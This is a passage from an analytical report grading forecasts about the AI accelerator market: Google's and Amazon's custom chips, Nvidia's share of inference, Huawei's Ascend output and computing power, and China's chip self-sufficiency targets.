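Forecasts for 2027 are bolder. In June 2026, Joseph Chen's *ASICs are coming for Nvidia's GPU dominance* (2026) reported a DIGITIMES analyst's view that custom chips could end that dominance within a year. On 30 November, DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026) forecast that servers with TPUs would make up more than 40% of the 4.65 million AI servers shipped in 2027, overtaking Nvidia's. In October the same firm had forecast that Nvidia would still lead Google, by 35.1% to 30.9%, but both forecasts can be right because the earlier one counted chips. Forty per cent of 4.65 million is 1.86 million servers, so 8 million TPUs would average about four per server, while Nvidia would put more chips into fewer servers. Google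 could therefore pass Nvidia in servers in 2027 while still trailing it in chips, revenue and computing power.

TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expands Product Portfolio to Address AI Training and Inference* (2026) forecast that servers with custom chips of every kind would reach only "nearly 40%" of shipments by 2030. DIGITIMES expects Google alone to pass that level three years earlier.

### Custom chips for sale

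Most forecasts assumed that cloud companies would use custom chips for their own services and rent out the rest. Since late 2025, AI developers have committed to far more of these chips than before, and Google and Amazon have begun to sell the hardware itself.

Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, the largest deal in Google Cloud's history. If all of them were Ironwoods, they would have more than half the computing power of all the TPUs Google owned at the end of that year. Anthropic depends heavily on both Google's and Amazon's chips, which shows that a leading AI developer can do without Nvidia for much of its work.

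Ghoshal (2026) reported in July, in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, that Google had started selling TPUs for customers' own premises that year but still kept most of them for itself. TPUs now run in Meta's data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. In 2027 Oracle will become the first competing cloud to offer them (Hale 2026, *'The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute'*). In October Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that nearly 100 customers wanted TPUs and that it expected TPU revenue to grow in 2027.

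Amazon followed a few months later. In August, Joseph Chen's *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said its chip business was running at more than $25 billion a year and that there was a "real chance" of selling Trainium outside its own cloud. The $25 billion includes Amazon's Graviton CPUs, so it overstates the accelerator business. By October Amazon had decided to sell Trainium outside its cloud, a choice that Chen's *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call* (2026) connects with its supply of manufacturing capacity at TSMC. Amazon is now testing Trainium in data centres it doesn't operate and plans to supply complete systems, not loose chips, from late 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers* (2026).

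The companies' statements about these sales are hard to compare. ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026) reports that Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told investors in September that its TPU business was twice the size of its nearest cloud rival's. If he meant Amazon and was using Jassy's figure of $25 billion, TPUs would bring in about $50 billion a year, half of Google Cloud's annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Kurian was more likely comparing only accelerators, or counting sales in some other way.

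OpenAI has taken a third route, designing its own accelerators instead of renting or buying another company's design. In October 2025 it agreed with Broadcom to install 10 gigawatts of them, starting in the second half of 2026, and it presented the first, called Jalapeño, on 24 June 2026. OpenAI says that its engineers took the chip from design to production in nine months with help from its own models, and that the company's own early tests show much better performance per watt than current leading chips. The nine-month schedule may matter more than the performance, because faster design would lower the fixed cost that keeps smaller buyers out and would leave less time for models to change before a chip arrives.

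While Google kept its TPUs in its own buildings, a foreign company could at most rent time on them. Once Google sells the chips to outside customers, governments also have to watch for resale and smuggling, as with Nvidia's GPUs.

### Nvidia's share of inference

Many forecasts of Nvidia's decline concern inference. A company that serves one model to millions of users has the steady workload that suits a custom chip, and Tom's Hardware puts the saving over ordinary GPUs at up to 65%. The consultancy Deloitte expected inference to make up two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026.

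Yet in June 2026, Charlene Chen reported in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* that Nvidia's dominance was spreading from training into inference. Nvidia had spent the spring preparing for that market. Generating an answer one word at a time requires a chip to fetch data very quickly, and a GPU's HBM is too slow for the fastest replies. Nvidia therefore turned the technology it had acquired from Groq into a separate chip, the Groq 3 LPU, which keeps data in memory on the processor itself.

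Such memory is fast but small. Each chip holds 500 megabytes, and a full rack holds 128 gigabytes, less than a single AMD MI300X. Nvidia therefore divides the work between two kinds of chip. Its Rubin GPUs, which have plenty of memory, read the prompt and keep track of the conversation, and the LPUs generate the words. TrendForce expected the first of these chips to ship in the second half of 2026. Amazon is aiming at the same customers with the Trainium3SR, a chip for fast replies that it presented in December.

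Sales data cannot confirm the June report, because an owner can use the same GPU for training one day and inference the next, but they do limit what Nvidia's share of inference could be. Suppose that inference takes two-thirds of all computing, as Deloitte expected, and that Nvidia has 65% of the total. If every training run in the world used Nvidia's chips, training would account for 33 of those 65 points, and the remaining 32 would give Nvidia 32 ÷ 67, or about 48%, of inference. If no training used Nvidia's chips, Nvidia would have nearly the whole inference market. The true figure lies between the two, so a forecaster who claims that Nvidia has already lost most of inference would need to show that its overall share is much lower or that inference is a smaller part of the total.

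### Scores

Most of these forecasts have dates that have not yet passed, so only a few can receive a final grade.

| Made | Forecast | Latest evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Schell: Nvidia "should not be too worried" | Sales multiplied, but Google became a large rival | Too vague to score |
| December 2024 | SemiAnalysis: Amazon's chips will "eventually" be competitive | Amazon is preparing to sell them to outsiders | Too vague to score |
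| September 2025 | DIGITIMES: custom chips grow 21% a year to 2029, GPUs 7% | 111% and 25% expected in 2027 | Not yet due, probably far too low |
| October 2025 | TrendForce: custom chips pass GPUs in 2026 | About 7.2 million against 8.5 million | Not yet due, almost certain to miss |
| December 2025 | DIGITIMES, via Lee and Kuo: 3.325 million TPUs in 2026 | About 3.4 million | Not yet due, on course |
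| January 2026 | TrendForce: custom chips in 27.8% of AI servers in 2026 | Cut slightly in April | Not yet due |
| January 2026 | Counterpoint Research: custom chips pass GPUs in 2028 | DIGITIMES expects 2027 | Not yet due |
| Spring 2026 | Broadcom: over $100 billion of AI chip revenue in 2027 | $10.7 billion forecast for one quarter of 2026 | Not yet due |
| October 2026 | DIGITIMES: Nvidia's share of chips falls to 35% in 2027 | About 49% in 2026 | Not yet due |

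TrendForce's forecast for 2026 may still come true late. The rule that allows twice the original horizon extends its deadline to early 2028, and custom chips would pass GPUs before then if DIGITIMES's forecast for 2027 is right.

Sales of custom chips can grow a lot without threatening Nvidia's income. To reach its $100 billion target, Broadcom would need to sell at more than twice the rate it expected in the spring of 2026, but Nvidia expects sales of $130 billion in a single quarter. Broadcom charges less for the same computing power, so this comparison understates how much computing its customers would gain.

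### Why the direction was easier to forecast than the date

The case for custom chips was sound and has hardly changed since 2017, but forecasters could not foresee how few companies would succeed with them. Only Google has taken a large share of the market, with Amazon far behind. A forecaster who reasoned that every cloud company had the same motive would have expected several programmes of Google's size by now. Google also had a decade of practice, its own software and enough internal demand to use the early generations of its chips while they were still poor substitutes for a GPU. Microsoft, Meta and Tesla had the motive and the money, but not this combination of advantages.

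Custom chips also grew alongside GPUs more than they replaced them. In January 2026 TrendForce expected the five largest North American cloud companies to spend 40% more on equipment and buildings that year. By August it expected a group of nine companies, in which those five accounted for nearly 90% of spending, to spend about 90% more, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). TrendForce noted stronger orders for Nvidia's racks while Google and Amazon were increasing production of their own chips. A cloud company that can use every accelerator it can get has no reason to cancel its GPU orders when its own chip arrives. If spending fell, the same company would probably use its own chips first and cut its orders from Nvidia, so a slump could change Nvidia's share faster than the boom has.

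Some forecasts were too early because of delays at Microsoft and Meta, while others have been too late because of demand from Anthropic and other outside customers. In January 2026 the research firm TechInsights raised its forecast for custom chips because Google and Amazon were planning more capacity, according to its *Datacenter AI Accelerators Q3 2025* (2026). Both companies, like Nvidia, need TSMC to build that capacity, so the forecasts for 2027 depend on how TSMC divides its output as well as on customer demand.

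## Official and think-tank forecasts of Huawei's AI chip output

The US government can restrict the chips of AMD, Google and Amazon as easily as Nvidia's, but it has less power over Huawei's Ascend accelerators, which are designed in China. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, and Huawei has since tried to move production to Chinese factories. How many Ascends Huawei could make became a political question in 2025, when the second Trump administration was deciding which Nvidia chips China could buy. The export controls would cost Nvidia sales and achieve little if Huawei was about to supply China anyway.

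### The forecasts of 2025

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, told a House subcommittee that Huawei's capacity to produce Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000", and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, a news report on the hearing, says he also warned against "a false sense of security" because China was "catching up quickly". The hearing was about the agency's funding, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget* (2025). Both statements helped Kessler's case, since the low figure suggested that the controls were working and the warning suggested that they needed more money, though he may well have believed both.

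David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was more worried. According to TechSpot, he told Bloomberg the same month that China was only one and a half to two years behind the United States in chip design, and that Huawei could soon start exporting. Sacks was arguing that very strict controls would help rivals catch up.

Other estimates for 2025 were higher than Kessler's. People familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000 chips. In September SemiAnalysis put the number at 805,000, up from 507,000 in 2024, and called the official figure "significantly off the mark" (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*). In a report to the US government that The Wire China has seen, Nvidia estimated that Huawei would sell 1 million AI chips in 2025 and would have "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand".

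In December 2025, President Trump gave Nvidia the permission it wanted to sell its H200 to China. By then, White House officials had concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. In six months, the administration had gone from one of the lowest public estimates to one of the highest, although the two estimates were for different years.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, responded that month. McGuire was a former government official who had helped design the controls. *China's AI Chip Deficit* compared Huawei's and Nvidia's total computing power rather than their chip counts. It made the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei would produce 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even so, Huawei would produce only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.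 In McGuire's median case, with half as many chips, the share was under 3% and fell to 1% by 2027.

In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview published in autumn 2025, McGuire had already explained why he thought companies exaggerated Huawei's strength. Once Washington was willing to let companies sell China chips slightly better than the best Chinese ones, he argued, anyone who wanted to sell there had a reason to praise Chinese chips. Jensen Huang had just said that China was "nanoseconds behind".

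### How many chips Huawei made

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that Huawei had produced 800,000 Ascends in 2025, four times Kessler's ceiling.

| Forecaster | Date | Ascend chips in 2025 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | June 2025 | At most 200,000 | Failed |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | June 2025 | 300,000–400,000 | Failed |
| Nvidia | 2025 | 1 million | Came true in part |
| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | 805,000 | Came true |
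| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 | Failed |
| McGuire, generous case | December 2025 | 800,000 | Came true, though McGuire meant it as an upper limit |

SemiAnalysis put Huawei's 2024 output at 507,000. If that is right, every lower forecast for 2025 implied a fall in output. Kessler's skill score is then 1 − 600/293, or about −1, because his error was about twice that of assuming no change. Nvidia's report put 2024 output lower, at 200,000 to 450,000. At 200,000, Kessler's ceiling equals the no-change baseline, and his score is 0. Nvidia's forecast scores about 0.3 on SemiAnalysis's figure for 2024.

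The SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI estimates match closely, but this provides less confirmation than it seems to, because both start from the same count of about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM that Chinese companies had stockpiled. An error in that count would affect both estimates.

Huawei's revenue provides a rough check that doesn't depend on the stockpile. In spring 2026 the Financial Times reported that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. The 2025 revenue works out to about $9,400 per chip for 800,000 chips, or $37,500 per chip for 200,000. The second price is nearly the $40,000 or so that Nvidia's far more powerful B300 costs. Some of the revenue may come from complete systems, but probably not enough to make 200,000 chips plausible.

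Kessler doesn't seem to have corrected his estimate in public. When he returned to the committee in July 2026 to ask for a larger budget, his prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler 2026), covered fines, smuggling cases and staffing but included no figure for Huawei's output.

### What counted as a chip

Part of the disagreement came from forecasters counting different things.

Kessler's figure of 200,000 was for production capacity, which should be at least as large as output. It is compatible with an output of 800,000 only if he meant chips that China could make without foreign parts. By that definition he was probably right. A TechInsights teardown, cited in a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), found that the 910C contained processor dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC had made the dies for a company that was secretly buying for Huawei.

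But Kessler also forecast how many chips Huawei would deliver to Chinese companies, and those companies received working accelerators wherever the parts came from, so his forecast was wrong in its ordinary meaning. Reporters also dropped some of his qualifications. Kessler had given a ceiling on capacity, but Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that Huawei would be able to make "just 200,000" chips.

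Counting dies as finished chips overstates Huawei's supply, because each 910C contains two dies. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs if none were lost in packaging. Nvidia's report described this stock as 2 to 3 million AI chips, and the House committee, which was arguing the opposite case, also wrote of nearly three million "chips".

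Press reports of Huawei's plans for 2026 also mixed chips and dies. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* carried a Bloomberg report that Huawei would make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* added that the plan allowed for up to 1.6 million dies across all models. A reader who mistook the dies for chips would have expected about twice as many accelerators as the plan could yield.

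The White House estimate of "a few million" 910Cs may have come from a similar confusion. Patel and colleagues calculated that China could make over 5 million in 2026 if it had enough HBM for every processor die, but they expected far fewer because it didn't. "A few million" was therefore a fair estimate of what Huawei could have made with enough memory, but a poor forecast of what it would ship.

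McGuire made a mistake of this kind too. *China's AI Chip Deficit* credits SemiAnalysis with a forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. But SemiAnalysis's September article estimated that Chinese-made HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910C chips in 2026. McGuire also called 800,000 chips double the highest public estimate for 2025, three months after SemiAnalysis had published an estimate of 805,000.

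### From chips to computing power

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, which agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own expectations. The total covers two generations, the 910C, which is the 2025 chip, and the newer Ascend 950. One version of the 950, the 950PR, is for processing a user's prompt and uses slower memory, while the 950DT is for generating the answer and uses HBM.

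Multiplying these numbers by each chip's rated speed gives computing power. A 910C has about 80% of an H100's rated speed, and a 950 has about half.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.5 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.5 | 160,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.8 | 340,000 |
| Huawei total | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 880,000 |
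| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 3.9 | 23 million |

Adjusted for performance, Huawei's output is 3.8% of Nvidia's (880,000 versus 23 million). Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each is nearly seven times as powerful. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the figure reaches 6%.

Huawei's real share may be lower, because Epoch AI's method favors the 910C. That chip cannot process 8-bit floating-point numbers directly, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 on 16-bit numbers. An H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit work as on 16-bit work, while a 910C runs no faster. If each 910C counted as 0.4 of an H100, Huawei's total would fall to about 710,000 and its share to 3%.

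Figures for single quarters are similar. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Huawei shipped 4.5% as much computing power as Nvidia. In the first quarter of 2026, Huawei sold 6% of the world's AI chips but only about 3% of the computing power, according to Epoch AI data that The Wire China cites.

McGuire's forecast of 4% for 2026 is therefore very close so far, and his 5% for 2025 was about right. The 2025 figure deserves little credit as a forecast because he made it in December of that year. The 2026 figure deserves more, although two overestimates partly cancelled out. He assumed 2 million Ascends and 6.75 million Nvidia chips, while Epoch AI expects 1.5 million and 5.9 million.

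### A fourfold error and the right conclusion

Kessler's number was badly wrong, but Huawei was still far from matching Nvidia. Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's is the product of two ratios:

relative output = (Huawei's chips ÷ Nvidia's chips) × (power per Huawei chip ÷ power per Nvidia chip)

An error in the first ratio changes the result by the same factor. When the true gap is about 25-fold, underestimating Huawei's chips by a factor of four makes the gap look 100-fold, and overestimating them by the same factor makes it look about sixfold. Nvidia is far ahead in all three cases. With its current mix of chips, Huawei would need to make about 39 million in 2026 to match Nvidia's output.

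Even the White House's high estimate doesn't support the conclusion that Huawei rivals Nvidia. Three million 910Cs would equal 2.4 million H100s, about a tenth of Nvidia's output in 2026. Nvidia's forecast to the government doesn't support its conclusion either, that Huawei could satisfy global demand. The forecast came much closer than Kessler's to the number of chips Huawei made in 2025, but its conclusion was further from the truth. According to The Wire China, Nvidia's report did not mention the difference in performance between the two companies' chips.

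The fourfold error matters much more for estimating how much computing power China's AI developers have. If Huawei had made 200,000 910Cs in 2025, they would have equalled 160,000 H100s. The largest data centre at the end of that year, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had the equivalent of about 275,000. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei actually made 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 of the older 910B, which has one die instead of two. Together these equalled about 580,000 H100s, about twice the computing power of Colossus. Kessler's ceiling would have seriously misled an official who wanted to know whether a Chinese company could train a leading model on domestic chips.

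SemiAnalysis made a related mistake about how many chips Huawei would produce in 2026. It forecast that without smuggled memory Huawei would make fewer Ascends than in 2025, and it dismissed slower kinds of memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei then built the 950PR around slower memory and planned 750,000 of them. Together with the 950DTs that use Chinese HBM, that makes 990,000 chips without any foreign memory, more than in 2025. But these chips come to only about 500,000 H100-equivalents, less than in 2025, so on these estimates the forecast was right about computing power.

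### The Ascend 950 against the B300 and H100

The H100 went on sale in 2022 and the B300 is a later Nvidia chip from the Blackwell generation.

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on 8-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | 1,000 | 1,979 | – |
| Speed on 4-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | 2,000 | – | 13,500 |
| Memory speed (terabytes per second) | 4 | 3.35 | 8 |
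| Approximate price | $20,000 (assumed) | – | $40,000 |

Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's 950 on 4-bit numbers, which developers increasingly use for inference, and about 3.4 times as fast per dollar. The two chips may have the same memory speed per dollar, about 0.2 gigabytes per second. That would help Huawei with the part of inference where a chip spends most of its time waiting for data. Both per-dollar comparisons rely on Epoch AI's guess at the 950's price.

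The 950 is weaker than its predecessor, the 910C, by the measure that American export rules use, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. McGuire saw this as a sign that Chinese factories were struggling. Epoch AI offers a compatible explanation, that Huawei shrank each of the chip's two dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. Defects matter more for the 950 because it is expected to depend much more heavily on SMIC, whose manufacturing process is less mature than TSMC's.

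That measure overstates the decline. The 910C performs about 800 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and has no faster mode for shorter floating-point numbers. The 950 performs 1,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, so a company that serves a model in 4-bit form should get more work from a 950 than from a 910C.

Huawei's chips also compare less well with Nvidia's than their rated speeds suggest. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, although its rated speed is 80% as high. DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascend chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. Huawei's software, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA.

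Sacks's estimate of a gap of one and a half to two years is too vague to score. It looks too small if it refers to finished chips. In June 2025 Huawei's best chip was still somewhat slower than the three-year-old H100, and Epoch AI expects a lag of three to four years until at least 2030. But Sacks spoke of design, and Huawei's engineers may well be less than two years behind in skill and much further behind in what their factories can produce. In 2019, when TSMC still made its chips, Huawei designed an accelerator that was faster on paper than Nvidia's best, according to McGuire.

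### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei admits that its chips are weaker than Nvidia's and tries to compensate by connecting more of them. Eric Xu, one of its chairmen, said in September 2025 that a single Ascend could not match an Nvidia chip, but that Huawei's linked systems were the most powerful in the world and would remain so "for years to come", according to IEEE ComSoc.

CloudMatrix 384, the first of these systems, connects 384 of Huawei's 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 has 72 Blackwell GPUs in one rack. McGuire estimates that a Blackwell is about five times as powerful as a 910C, which would make 384 of Huawei's chips equal to about 77 of Nvidia's, slightly more than one rack. White House officials found that the two systems performed about equally well, which helped persuade them to allow sales of the H200. The House committee objected that Huawei needed more than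 five times as many chips to match Nvidia's system.

When a model is split across chips, the chips must constantly exchange results, so the speed of the connections between them limits how useful the extra chips are.

| System | Chips | Speed of each chip's link (terabytes per second) | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 | Shipping |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | Shipping |
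| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 | Planned for late 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | 1.1 | Planned for late 2027 |

The quoted link speeds for the SuperPoDs and Nvidia's systems are similar but not directly comparable. In an NVL72 or a CloudMatrix, every chip can send data to any other at full speed, even when all are sending at once. Huawei cannot build such a network for thousands of chips, so it connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a SuperPoD. Neighbouring chips communicate quickly, but data for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. The quoted 1 terabyte per second is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network. Huawei has not published how fast data crosses the whole system.

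Software can avoid much of the congestion by assigning work that requires heavy communication to chips that are close together. Models with many specialised "experts" suit the SuperPoD fairly well, because spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip with less to store, and the messages between chips are small. Huawei may therefore narrow the gap on some tasks by more than its chip speeds suggest, but it has not released enough results from real workloads to show by how much.

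Linking chips lets more of them work on one task, but it doesn't add computing power. If Huawei put all of the roughly 1.07 million Ascend 950s it is expected to make in 2026 into SuperPoDs, it would have about 130 SuperPoDs. McGuire calculated that even with his generous assumptions, Huawei would make about 600 by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 of its racks.

In September 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, announced that the company had shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers, and that its largest clusters could support a million processors (AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026)). A single cluster of that size would use nearly a year's production of the 950. Wang did not say how many chips the 1,000 systems contained. If they were all CloudMatrix 384s, they would hold 384,000 chips, nearly twice Kessler's ceiling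 for 2025.

### Forecasts for 2026 to 2030

Huawei's clearest dated forecasts are its own launch dates, which reveal little about how many chips it will make. In September 2025 it promised the Ascend 950PR for the first quarter of 2026, the 950DT for the fourth quarter, the 960 for the end of 2027 and the 970 for the end of 2028, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). The 950PR arrived on time. A year after the announcement, Huawei split the 960 into two versions and moved the first, the 960DT, forward to the first quarter of 2027. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei also admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

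| Made | Forecast | Latest evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Huawei: 950PR in early 2026 | In mass production that quarter | Came true |
| September 2025 | Huawei: 960 at the end of 2027 | First version now planned for early 2027 | Not yet due |
| September 2025 | Huawei: 970 at the end of 2028 | – | Not yet due |
| December 2025 | White House: capable of "a few million" 910Cs in 2026 | About 430,000 | Not yet due, almost certain to miss if it means finished chips |
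| December 2025 | McGuire: Huawei at no more than 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 | About 3.8% | Not yet due, on course |
| December 2025 | McGuire: no more than 2% in 2027 | – | Not yet due |
| 2026 | Epoch AI: about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, 1% of Nvidia's output, using only Chinese HBM | – | Not yet due |
| 2026 | Epoch AI: Huawei's chips three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030 | – | Not yet due |

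By early December, no later count had replaced Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. At the end of September, Xu said that Ascends had outsold Nvidia's chips in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), but his statement is about market share there and doesn't include a number of chips.

The new date for the 960 could prove one of McGuire's forecasts wrong. He relied on Huawei's published plans, which the company can change faster than its factories, and expected it to have no chip better than the H200 until late 2027. Huawei now plans to launch the 960 three quarters earlier than before. The chip should be about twice as fast as the 950, which would put it level with the H200 on 8-bit numbers.

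Epoch AI's 1% for 2028 isn't directly comparable with the 3.8% for 2026, because the 2026 figure includes every Ascend, while the 2028 figure leaves out smuggled HBM and chips with slower memory, which make up half of this year's units. On the narrower definition, Huawei's output is about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, so the forecast is for an eightfold rise in two years. If Huawei also made two million chips with slower memory in 2028, each about as fast as an H100, its total would rise to 3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's output that year would be nearly 100 million, so Huawei's share would still be only about 3%.

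Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 if China expands its memory production faster than most analysts expect. That is up to a fifth of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. Epoch AI calls this estimate much rougher than its others because Huawei has not published the speed of the chip it will be selling in 2030.

Huawei is betting more heavily on stacking two layers of processor circuits, which would fit more transistors into the same area without finer printing. It plans to use the technique first in phones, then in Ascend chips starting in 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack its circuits in 2028, using a much finer manufacturing process.

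## Forecasts of China's self-sufficiency and of Nvidia's share there

China's AI companies can buy accelerators from Huawei, smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon, or foreign suppliers. A self-sufficiency forecast predicts what share of chips Chinese suppliers will provide. China ended 2025 far below its best-known self-sufficiency target for chips of all kinds. Forecasts that Nvidia would lose the Chinese AI chip market have largely come true, although Chinese chips still cannot match the ones they replaced.

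### What the 70% target covered

In May 2015 the Chinese government published Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan to strengthen ten industries. Its most quoted figure is 70% self-sufficiency by 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chipmakers, told US trade officials that this was a goal for semiconductors, and many press reports say the same.

The plan itself required the figure across the economy for "core basic components and key basic materials", as Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian (2025) explain in *Made in China 2025*, a staff report for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Chips are arguably core components, but the plan gave them no figure of their own. In an old example of the confusion, element14, an electronics website, cited DIGITIMES for a Chinese goal of 40% self-sufficiency in chips in 2020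 and 70% in 2025, which are the plan's figures for components and materials.

Government advisers did publish figures for chips a few months later, in a technical roadmap. The English translation, CSET's *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2020), puts Chinese output at 49% of domestic demand in 2020 and 75% in 2030. It gives no overall figure for 2025, but if output and demand had grown at steady rates between those dates, the share that year would have been about 61%. The roadmap's 2025 target for mobile-phone chips was 40% of the Chinese market.

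The starting figure for these projections was doubtful. The advisers assumed that Chinese output already met 41% of demand in 2015. The American market research firm IC Insights put the figure at 15.1% in 2014 (Ding 2020, *China ‘Unlikely’ to Reach Goal of 70% Self-Sufficiency in Chip Production*). The advisers probably included the revenue of chip designers and packaging companies, while IC Insights counted only the chips that factories in China produced. *The Potential Impacts of the Made in China 2025 Roadmap* (Kim and VerWey 2019) found that the roadmap's numbers required "highly questionable assumptions" about growth.

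### IC Insights' forecast of slow progress

In January 2021 IC Insights forecast that factories in China would make 19.4% of the chips the country bought in 2025, up from 15.9% in 2020 (eeNews Analog, *China will miss 2025 IC self-sufficiency goals*). The outcome comes from the *McClean Report November 2025* (2025), part of an annual market report that TechInsights took over from IC Insights, so the forecast and the outcome should use similar definitions.

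| Chips of all kinds, 2025 | IC Insights' forecast | TechInsights' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Made in China | $43.2 billion | $33.6 billion |
| Bought in China | about $223 billion | $183.0 billion |
| Share | 19.4% | 18.4% |

The forecast was 29% too high for production and 22% too high for the market, so the two errors nearly cancelled out in the forecast of China's share. IC Insights missed the share by one point and the no-change baseline missed it by 2.5, which gives IC Insights a skill score of 1 − 1.0/2.5, or about 0.6. That score is sensitive to small errors in the data. IC Insights revised its figure for 2019 from 15.7% to 14.7% within a year, and if the true figure for 2025 were one point lower, the skill score would be −0.3. The forecast counts as having come true because a miss of one point is within the uncertainty of the data.

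If the 70% target is read as a goal for chips, China missed it by more than 50 points. China needed to raise its share by about 55 points from the 2014 level and raised it by about three. The target's skill score is about −15, and such scores mean little below −9. Blaugher and colleagues also cite a higher estimate, that China would get 30% of its chips from local manufacturers by the end of 2025. By that estimate, IC Insights was too pessimistic, but China still missed the target. Under the rule on lateness, the grade would rise if China reached 70% by 2035.

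A government's target differs from an analyst's forecast, however, because it can serve its purpose even if nobody expects to meet it. Beijing wanted officials and banks to invest, and by 2024 state-led investment in China's chip industry had passed $150 billion, roughly three times what the United States set aside for chip production under its CHIPS Act.

Even the 18.4% overstates China's independence, because it includes factories in China owned by foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. These companies have to obey their own governments and, in many cases, American export rules. In 2020 foreign-owned factories made nearly two-thirds of China's chip output, and companies with headquarters in China supplied only 5.9% of the chips the country bought.

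Chinese chip executives have since proposed a new goal of 80% self-sufficiency during the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, according to Chinascope's *China Targets Raising Semiconductor Self-Sufficiency to 80 Percent*. On TechInsights' measure, China would have to gain about 60 percentage points in five years.

### Success in other industries

China did much better elsewhere. Blaugher and colleagues judged that it broadly met its goals in five of the ten sectors, including electric vehicles, electrical equipment and ships. It fell short where a few foreign companies already dominated and guarded the specialised knowledge newcomers needed, as in aviation and chips. It also made large gains in some sectors where it missed its goals. In older kinds of chips, such as those in cars and household appliances, Chinese companies' share of world production capacity rose from 19% in 2015 to 33% in 2023.

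The research firm Rhodium Group reached a similar conclusion in *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that has long complained about Chinese subsidies. Rhodium found that newer Chinese companies had taken market share from foreign ones in every targeted sector, but that China still depended heavily on foreign suppliers for cutting-edge chips, commercial aircraft and high-end machine tools. The two reports differ on medicine, which the Commission's staff list among the successes and Rhodium among the weaker sectors. Of the foreign companies that Rhodium surveyed, 62% predicted that their Chinese competitors would catch up within five to ten years, which means between 2030 and 2035.

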